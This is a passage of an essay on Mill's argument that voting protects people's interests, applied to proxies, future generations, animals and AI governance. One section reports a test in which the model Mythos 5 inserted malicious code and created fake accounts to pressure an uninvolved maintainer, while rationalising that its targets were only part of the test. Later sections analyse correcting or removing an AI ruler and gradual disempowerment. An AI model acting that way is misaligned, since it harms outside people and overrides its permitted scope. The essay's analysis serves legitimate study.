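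The new voters might have some influence. The House of Lords Library counted 120 constituencies in 2024 where 16- and 17-year-olds outnumbered the winner's majority, up from 88 in 2017. If MPs react as Swedish councils did to foreign voters, those representing these 120 seats will take the most interest in sixth-form colleges. But two researchers quoted by the library point out that not all young people will vote, and those who do will not all vote the same way.

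If 16-year-olds could vote, they would not need a proxy and could vote against an MP who neglected their interests. Younger children would still depend on other people's votes. Their older brothers and sisters might remember what was wrong with the school, but would soon have other concerns.

### Adults with severe cognitive disabilities

Most children eventually get a vote, but someone with a profound cognitive disability may never be able to cast one. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in 2009 that a guardian should vote on such a person's behalf. She points out that a mother who votes with her disabled son in mind still has only one vote, though "there are two people with that interest, not one".

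Nussbaum saw that a guardian allowed to vote on behalf of someone in his care might vote twice for the candidate he prefers. She replied that guardians could also misuse their power over property and medical care, and that we rely on decent guardians to keep their own interests separate from those of the people they look after. Kleinfeld and Sachs support her proposal, but would not let care homes or other institutions cast the votes. The proposal may affect more people as populations age, and Kleinfeld and Sachs cite a projection that as many as 15 million Americans may have dementia by 2050.

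Jason Karlawish and his colleagues, writing about voters with dementia, object that a vote, like jury service, cannot be delegated. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that an election, unlike a jury, exists partly to give each citizen's interests their due weight. János Fiala-Butora, Michael Stein and Janet Lord object that a proxy replaces the disabled person's own choice, and that guardians would have too few votes to influence politicians.

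Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that the scheme takes nothing from people who already cannot vote. This is true only if the law excludes the right people. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had wrongly taken the vote from a man with manic depression merely because he was under partial guardianship. A vote cast by his guardian would have been a poor substitute for his own, since he could make up his own mind.

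British law does not disqualify anyone from voting because they lack mental capacity, but it forbids anyone else to make a voting decision for them. People who need help can bring a companion to the polling station. These rules protect people who can choose with support, but in practice they leave those who cannot express any choice without a vote. Letting a proxy vote for them would give politicians some reason to consider their interests. It might also tempt families or care homes to vote on behalf of people who could have chosen for themselves if someone had explained the candidates to them. A law on proxies would therefore have to cover only people who cannot choose even with help.

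A relative who knew a woman before she developed dementia, or a machine trained on her letters, might guess quite well how she would have voted, but her interests may have changed since. Suppose her son is her guardian and will inherit her house. A law requiring more nurses in care homes would benefit her, but it would also raise her fees and leave him less to inherit. If he took money from her bank account, a court could make him repay it and appoint another guardian, but nobody would know if he cast her vote against the extra nurses.

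### People not yet born

Demeny's scheme might help future generations a little, because a parent who votes on behalf of a baby has some reason to think about the end of the century. It does nothing for people who will live two hundred years from now. They will inherit the climate and radioactive waste that present voters leave, and present voters can often save money at their expense. Nobody can ask them what they want, but we can be fairly sure they will need clean water.

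Some governments have appointed officials to speak for people who cannot vote. In 2015, Wales passed a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and that created a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner can advise these bodies, examine their work and make recommendations, but cannot block a decision or fine anyone. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

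The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than a billion pounds. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against a planning inspector's recommendation, giving the cost and the damage to local wetlands as his reasons. Howe may well have helped to change the argument, and the case is often cited as proof of the commissioner's influence, but Drakeford might have reached the same decision without her.

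Other people have found the law hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it in court to stop the closure of a school in the Afan valley, the judge refused to let that part of the case go ahead. The Welsh government appoints the commissioner and can dismiss one who is unfit for the job. Commissioners serve a single seven-year term, which removes one reason to please ministers. But only the politicians who benefit from a quiet commissioner could do anything about one who did the job lazily.

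Hungary's official had more power. In 2008 its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the first ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, take part in court cases and press authorities to halt projects that threatened serious environmental damage. Under changes made by the next parliament, the ombudsman became a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012, with fewer independent powers, and Fülöp resigned that year. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after its first five-year term.

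Two cases are not many, and the Hungarian government was weakening other independent bodies at the time. But politicians have an obvious reason to get rid of an official who can delay their projects, and the people whom the official protects cannot vote to keep the office. Parliament removed the East India Company's directors in the same way. The Welsh office may have lasted longer partly because ministers can ignore its advice. Living voters who care about the distant future can defend such an office, but its survival then depends on how many of them there are.

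### Animals

Mill thought laws should protect animals from cruelty, and he compared their position with that of children. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka go much further, arguing that domesticated animals should count as citizens because humans bred them to live in human society and made them depend on it. They would treat wild animals more like foreign nations, with a right to their own territory.

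Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on work about people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can often show what they want to someone who knows them well. A dog can also show that she would rather go to the park than stay in the car. Donaldson and Kymlicka want representatives for animals to take part in making laws, in local planning, and on the boards that run professions and public services, but they do not propose that a dog's owner cast a vote for her.

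Mill's worry applies to a hen if her suffering matters, even if she is not a citizen. Anyone who thinks that animals have no interests worth a government's attention will reject this. Guardians are also less reliable for hens than for children. A mother suffers if her child is ill, but shoppers save money when farmers keep hens in smaller cages, and most shoppers never see the hens.

The Party for the Animals has had members in the Dutch parliament since 2006. They can question ministers and propose laws, much as Mill did for women, but they answer to the people who elected them. If those voters care more about dogs than hens, the party has little to lose by neglecting hens. Under a 2022 law, Britain set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals. A minister has to reply to Parliament within three months, but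 ministers choose the committee's members and do not have to act on its reports.

From 1992, a lawyer in the Swiss canton of Zurich represented animals in criminal cruelty cases. The last to hold the post, Antoine Goetschel, represented a dead pike after an angler boasted of having fought it for about ten minutes. Goetschel lost the case. In 2010, Swiss voters rejected by more than two to one a proposal to appoint such lawyers nationwide, and Zurich abolished its own post later that year.

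## Whether an AI that knows everyone's interests still needs voters

A preference model is an AI system that predicts what a person wants or would choose. Such models can now make some guesses about what adults want. If they became accurate enough, an MP could find out how a strike looks to a weaver without giving any weaver a vote. Mill's argument would then have to rest on what rulers want and what they make time for.

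### How well AI predicts people's answers

Most preference models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A researcher gives the model facts about a person and has it answer questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. Each of them talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in long surveys. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 this material, except for the answers they wanted it to predict, and compared its predictions with people's real answers. The main questions came from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as politics, religion and family.

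| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Basic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's own answers are not always consistent, so a model is unlikely to do much better than 79.5%. The best model closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

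People's decisions about money were harder to predict. The participants also played games with real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, and the interviews did not improve the predictions at all. Claude predicted that people would be more calculating than they were. This weakness matters because many political questions are also about sharing money with strangers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less impressive results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.629 and a perfect match scores 1, the twins scored 0.748, and a model given only basic facts about each person scored 0.746. The twins were slightly better than that model at predicting which people would give higher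 answers than others, but the correlation with people's actual answers was only about 0.20, and it was lower on political questions.

The two studies measured accuracy differently and used different models, so their scores are not directly comparable. The questions may explain part of the gap, since Park and colleagues mostly used a standard survey, while many of the other study's questions were new. Governments often decide things that no survey has asked about, so the other study's harder test may be closer to politics.

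Mill would have wanted to know whose answers the models get wrong. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people, whom rulers already tend to understand best. The cause may be too little information, because in the other study the gap in accuracy by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 once the model had the interviews and surveys. A model could also look accurate overall and still misjudge the people who differ most from their neighbours. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, found that guesses close to what is typical can produce a low average error.

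*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Models trained on some of the choices predicted others more accurately than assuming that everyone on the left wants all of Lula's proposals and everyone on the right wants all of Bolsonaro's. A model like this can sometimes predict which of the winner's promises a voter disliked, which a ballot paper does not record.

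### Filling in for people who stay away

Politicians have little reason to please people who seldom vote, so one suggestion is to let an AI vote on their behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes a test of this with more than 50,000 AI stand-ins for absent voters in 363 voting scenarios. The scenarios included national elections and residents' votes on how to spend part of a city's budget.

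The effect of the stand-ins' mistakes depended on how the organisers counted the votes. Under the usual method, the most popular projects win until the money runs out, and wrong guesses could change the result considerably. Wrong guesses made no significant difference under fairer methods such as equal shares, which gives each voter control of an equal slice of the budget. Supporters of a project pool their slices to pay for it, much as Hare's scattered minorities would have pooled their votes to elect a member. When the Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares to spend 50,000 francs in 2023, 17 of 33 projects won funding, whereas 7 would have won under the usual method.

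The stand-ins were more useful for people likely to abstain than for voters in general, and under the fairer methods they saved some projects that would have lost because of low turnout. Pournaras still concludes that nothing can replace people's own participation. Several of the tested models are now years old, and newer ones might predict votes better. But researchers can check a prediction only against a real vote, and people who never vote may differ from those who do.

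Politicians' incentives also change slightly when a model casts people's votes. Suppose the model learned in 2023 that a woman cares about buses, and her street began to flood in 2025. A mayor who wants her vote has more reason to improve the buses than to mend the drains, because the drains won't affect her vote until somebody updates the model. The woman can correct this if she is free to vote herself. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes similar proxies for company shareholders, who can usually sell their shares as another remedy.

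### Replacing the election with an estimate

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen a year and then works out who should govern. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) uses the story to introduce real systems for finding out what a group wants. In some recent systems, a language model drafts statements that the group might agree on and predicts how each member would rate them.

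Revel and Pénigaud object to treating the result as binding, however accurate the predictions are. They argue that a public has no single will for a machine to find, because the answer depends partly on the method used to combine people's views. In a town with three equal groups of voters, for example, the first group might rank drains above the school and the school above buses. The second might rank the school first, then buses, then drains, and the third buses first, then drains, then the school. Two-thirds would then prefer drains to the school, two-thirds the school to buses, and two-thirds buses to drains, so even a perfect prediction of every resident's ranking would not settle what the town as a whole wants.

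People also change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, so a model trained on last month's answers may describe opinions they no longer hold. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use these systems as "compasses" that help people discuss what to do.

This is a good reason not to call a model's output the will of the people, but elections have the same defect, since a different voting system can produce a different winner. Elections also let people remove whoever is in charge. Multivac's citizens could not do that if the computer chose badly, which is the more serious objection for Mill's purposes.

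### Better advice for the same rulers

If an AI could predict people's preferences perfectly and also knew their interests, it could tell which family needed new water pipes, even if the family didn't know about the lead in the old ones. Whether votes would still be necessary would depend on who decided how to use that knowledge.

Elected rulers who used such an AI as an adviser would make fewer honest mistakes. The council that replaced its tenants' swings with a rose garden would have known that the tenants wanted swings. An AI could also draft plans for thousands of neglected problems at once, which would partly address Mill's worry that rulers are too busy. The minister who had time for only two problems might then also deal with the foul water.

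The minister would have the same reasons to act as before. In the 100-unit example, people without votes got only 5.7 units from a ruler who already understood them perfectly.

Perfect prediction could even weaken some people's votes. Suppose a mayor learns that, of 100 voters, 40 will support her whatever she does and 45 never will. She needs only 11 of the other 15 to win, and can ignore everyone else. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, both parties have reason to court every voter because neither can be sure how anyone will vote. A perfect predictor would remove that uncertainty.

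AI can also advise voters, and might help them notice which politicians had served them badly. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested how a chatbot matched German voters to parties. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while a model using experts' ratings of the parties chose the AfD for 20%, and only 15% reported voting for it. The chatbot hardly ever recommended two other parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The test left out some of voters' reasons for choosing a party, so a mismatch does not prove that the advice was bad. When people misjudge parties on their own, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if millions relied on the same chatbot, its mistakes would all favor the same parties.

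### Governing on somebody's instructions

An AI might run the government on orders from a minister or a company. If voters could remove the minister, they would have as much control over the AI as they now have over the civil service, and people without votes would be no safer than before. A company answers to its shareholders. Its customers can switch to another company if its chatbot is bad, but residents cannot easily move away if it runs their courts.

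Mill objected that the government of India was responsible to somebody other than the people it governed, which he thought was as likely to do harm as good. The same objection applies to an AI that knows everyone's interests, because its knowledge would not help the people it governed if its controller did not want to use that knowledge for them. Similarly, Sir Richard Temple knew how to prevent a famine in 1877, but his superiors wanted to save money.

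Knowledge could make things worse for the governed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, rulers give the poor just enough to prevent a revolt. A ruler who does not know exactly how much that is has to leave a margin for error. Suppose group B would revolt if it got less than 3 of the 100 units. A ruler who is unsure of that number might give it 8, but one with a perfect predictor could give it 3.

Human officials also sometimes refuse to carry out orders, or warn the public about them. An obedient AI would do neither unless its controller allowed it. Making an AI follow instructions more reliably therefore makes it safer for the person giving the instructions, but it makes the AI safer for everyone else only if that person is accountable to them.

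### An AI that nobody can redirect

The protective argument is weakest against an AI that has sound goals and that nobody can redirect. Suppose it gives everyone's interests equal weight, never tires of anyone's problems, and has no money to make or friends to favour. Mill's premise that people prefer themselves to others would not apply to it. His points about limited time and seeing things from outside would not apply either, because the AI would have time for every estate and would know how each problem looked to its residents.

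Such a ruler would also have advantages over elected governments. It would not neglect a group because its members did not vote or always supported the same party. It could consider the interests of babies, people with dementia and people not yet born, none of whom can use a vote. An AI that cared equally about everyone would not have left millions of India's children underfed, as elected governments did.

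An AI that could not act against the people would also come closer than any parliament has to Mill's ideal of rulers who cannot misuse power. Elections might then be the greater danger, since a majority could vote to dismiss the AI and resume neglecting a minority. Mill accepted that preventing a greater evil could justify leaving people without a vote.

If all this were certain, the protective argument would give no reason to keep the vote. Mill would have to rely on his separate claim that people with no part in their government become passive, as he did with the all-seeing despot. But the case depends on several things that are very hard to establish, beginning with whether the AI's goals are sound.

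### Who chooses and checks the goals

Someone has to decide what an AI governing a society should try to maximise. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established science for making that choice. Whoever makes it temporarily holds the power that Mill worried about, and may unintentionally favour people like themselves.

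Even an instruction that sounds harmless can have this effect. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. In one version, the model predicted how each person would vote. In another, it estimated how good each result would be for that person, and voted for the one with the higher value of

αu_short + (1 − α)u_long

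where u_short and u_long are the benefits to the person in the short and long run, and α is the weight on the short run. With most of the weight on the long run, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, which was close to the models' own default view.

Support for cutting carbon emissions rose too, from 75% to nearly 100%. Most experts favour such cuts, so this looks like good judgment. But reasonable people disagree about immigration, and there the same instruction mostly replaced the voters' opinions with the model's. The shifts were especially clear for Republicans and people on low incomes. The models in the study are old and the voters were imaginary, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, but the difficulty of telling wise guardianship from bias probably does. Burke had the same problem when he trusted members of Parliament to know their constituents' interests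 better than the constituents did.

People might hope to check an AI's goals by asking it what it would do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model tried to slip malicious code into software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted.

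Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A hacking test is very different from running a health service, but the result shows that a model can correctly say who would suffer from an action and still take it. An official who wanted to know whether an AI would neglect an estate would have to watch what it did there.

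### How to weigh people's interests against each other

Perfect knowledge of everyone's interests does not settle what to do when those interests conflict. Suppose a new reservoir would save each of 20,000 people £50 a year but flood the homes of 40 families, and the loss to each family is as bad as losing £20,000 a year. The gains add up to £1 million a year and the losses to £800,000, so an AI that maximises the total would build the reservoir. An AI with the same facts but a different reasonable goal, sparing anyone a very large loss, would not build it.

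Steingrüber and Baum (2025) start from this kind of disagreement in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If experts could prove that one goal was right, that proof would justify giving the AI that goal. They can't, so imposing their choice on everyone needs another justification. Advocates of democracy argue that giving everyone affected a say would provide one.

Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about how strongly this supports democracy. One common argument is that people know what is good for them, but its defenders have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Another uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and decide independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But voters influence one another, and people who all consult the same chatbot don't make independent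 mistakes. The theorem would also support decisions by a large panel of experts. And it assumes that the question has a right answer, so it is hard to use in a case for democracy that starts by doubting whether there is one.

They find more promise in the argument that experts who choose an AI's goals may wrongly coerce the people who have to live with it. But this argument works only if an AI's goals can coerce people, that coercion would be wrong, and a democratic choice would remedy the wrong when experts could not. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, and adding safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

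Voting would not necessarily save the 40 families either, since the other residents could easily outvote them. But the families could still reopen the question by looking for allies, or by making the councillors who approved the reservoir defend it at the next election. If the AI's goal were fixed for ever, they could do nothing once it had made its calculation.

### How people could correct a mistake

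Even sound goals can become unsuitable. An AI told in 1861 to serve everyone's interests might have adopted Victorian ideas about wives' interests. If nobody could redirect it, a selfish minister couldn't misuse it, but the people it governed also couldn't correct it when those ideas changed. If someone could redirect it, people would need to know who that was and whether that person answered to them.

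People who could complain to an AI but not vote would depend on its willingness to listen, though a good AI might listen and correct itself. The AI would also have nothing of its own at stake, since it does not drink the water that residents drink and no judge could make it repay money it had misspent.

Alternatively, voters could let the AI govern and keep only the right to replace it every few years. They could judge it by its results, as voters judge an incumbent in Ferejohn's model, without understanding how it works. But they might dismiss a good AI by mistake.

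Some invented numbers show what the choice turns on. Suppose an AI with bad goals would do 1,000 points of harm if nobody removed it, and voters would have an even chance of noticing and removing it in time. The right to remove it is then worth 500 points on average if the goals are bad. If the goals are good, suppose voters have a one in ten chance of wrongly removing the AI, which would do 100 points of harm, or 10 on average. With q as the chance that the goals are bad, keeping the vote is worthwhile if

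500q > 10(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is more than about 2%. If voters were likelier to dismiss a good AI, or if doing so were more harmful, the threshold would be higher. A defender of the unelected AI therefore has to show that it is very probably safe, and that voters would do serious damage. After the tests of Mythos 5, few people could put the chance of bad goals in a current model below 2% with much confidence.

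The vote is worth less in this calculation if the AI can hide its failures or persuade people not to mind them. Mill saw that publicity is useless when the public pays no attention, and it is harmful when the ruler decides what the public sees.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

The argument so far depends on rulers obeying election results. One reason they do is that they need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, and these citizens can make trouble if a ruler ignores them. In what political scientists call "rentier states", governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government with enough oil can pay its soldiers and supporters without taxing most of the population, so it has less need to bargain with the public.

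Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could put every government in this position. As companies replace workers with AI, more tax revenue comes from AI profits and less from wages. AI also takes over work in the police, the army and the civil service, so rulers depend less on people who might refuse an order. Governments that resist these changes may fall behind their rivals. People still vote, but a ruler could ignore their votes with little risk. None of this requires an AI to rebel, and each step may look like an improvement, with lower crime and better services.

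The fall in revenue from work could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how much a rise in taxes shrinks taxable work. Workers in the United States now receive about 60% of national income. If ε is 0.5, the government could raise at most 46% of national income by taxing them. If their share fell to 10%, the government could raise at most 9.5%.

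Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the use of AI at a percentage of what customers pay for it. The tax could keep public services running, but it would not restore much of people's old bargaining power, since the money would no longer come from their work. The government would still gain when citizens had money to spend on AI, but if that money came from the government in the first place, this would give citizens only weak leverage.

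### Objections to the comparison with oil states

Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend more on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Using records going back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that countries do not generally become less democratic as their oil income grows. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

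Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Alaska also depends largely on oil, and pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and more than four in five said no. Politicians there have good reason to fear voters, even though those voters pay no state income tax. In Kuwait, citizens elected a parliament that often challenged ministers, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

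These examples suggest that voters can keep their power over a rich government if their institutions are strong before the government becomes rich. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and Alaska is part of a larger country that would not let a governor cancel an election. Neither government has been completely independent of its people, so these examples only partially test what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

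Pensioners are a better counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people they need. Most no longer work and will never serve in an army, but politicians court them because they vote. If everyone were in the same position, competition for votes could still make parties share out the income from AI. The models of Lindbeck and Weibull and of Meltzer and Richard work this way, since neither requires voters to be useful for anything except winning elections.

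The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to make the loser of an election leave office. Black southerners' constitutional right to vote meant little until the federal government enforced it. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. A ruler whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would not risk such a refusal. Today's pensioners are safe partly because the younger people who serve as police and soldiers expect election results to be obeyed.

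Another objection is that the economy, the government and public opinion keep each other in check. If companies gained too much power, voters could have the government restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that grow rich from AI could do the same. This example shows only that the checks can fail, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking, though its victims had to wait a long time.

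AI could also make voters more powerful. American suffrage societies needed many volunteers to keep files on how politicians had voted, but an AI working for a tenants' association could compile such files in an afternoon. Whether this would give voters more power overall depends on who controls the AI and what it costs, and rulers would have the same tools.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is a forecast, and nobody has yet seen a government that can do without its people. It is most convincing about timing. While governments still need human taxpayers, soldiers and officials, voters can insist on laws that keep people in charge of the police and the counting of votes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor won the vote at moments when rulers feared them, and the vote went on protecting them afterwards. Voters who want similar protection against a government run by machines would have to demand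 it while they could still bring the government down by refusing to work, fight or pay taxes.
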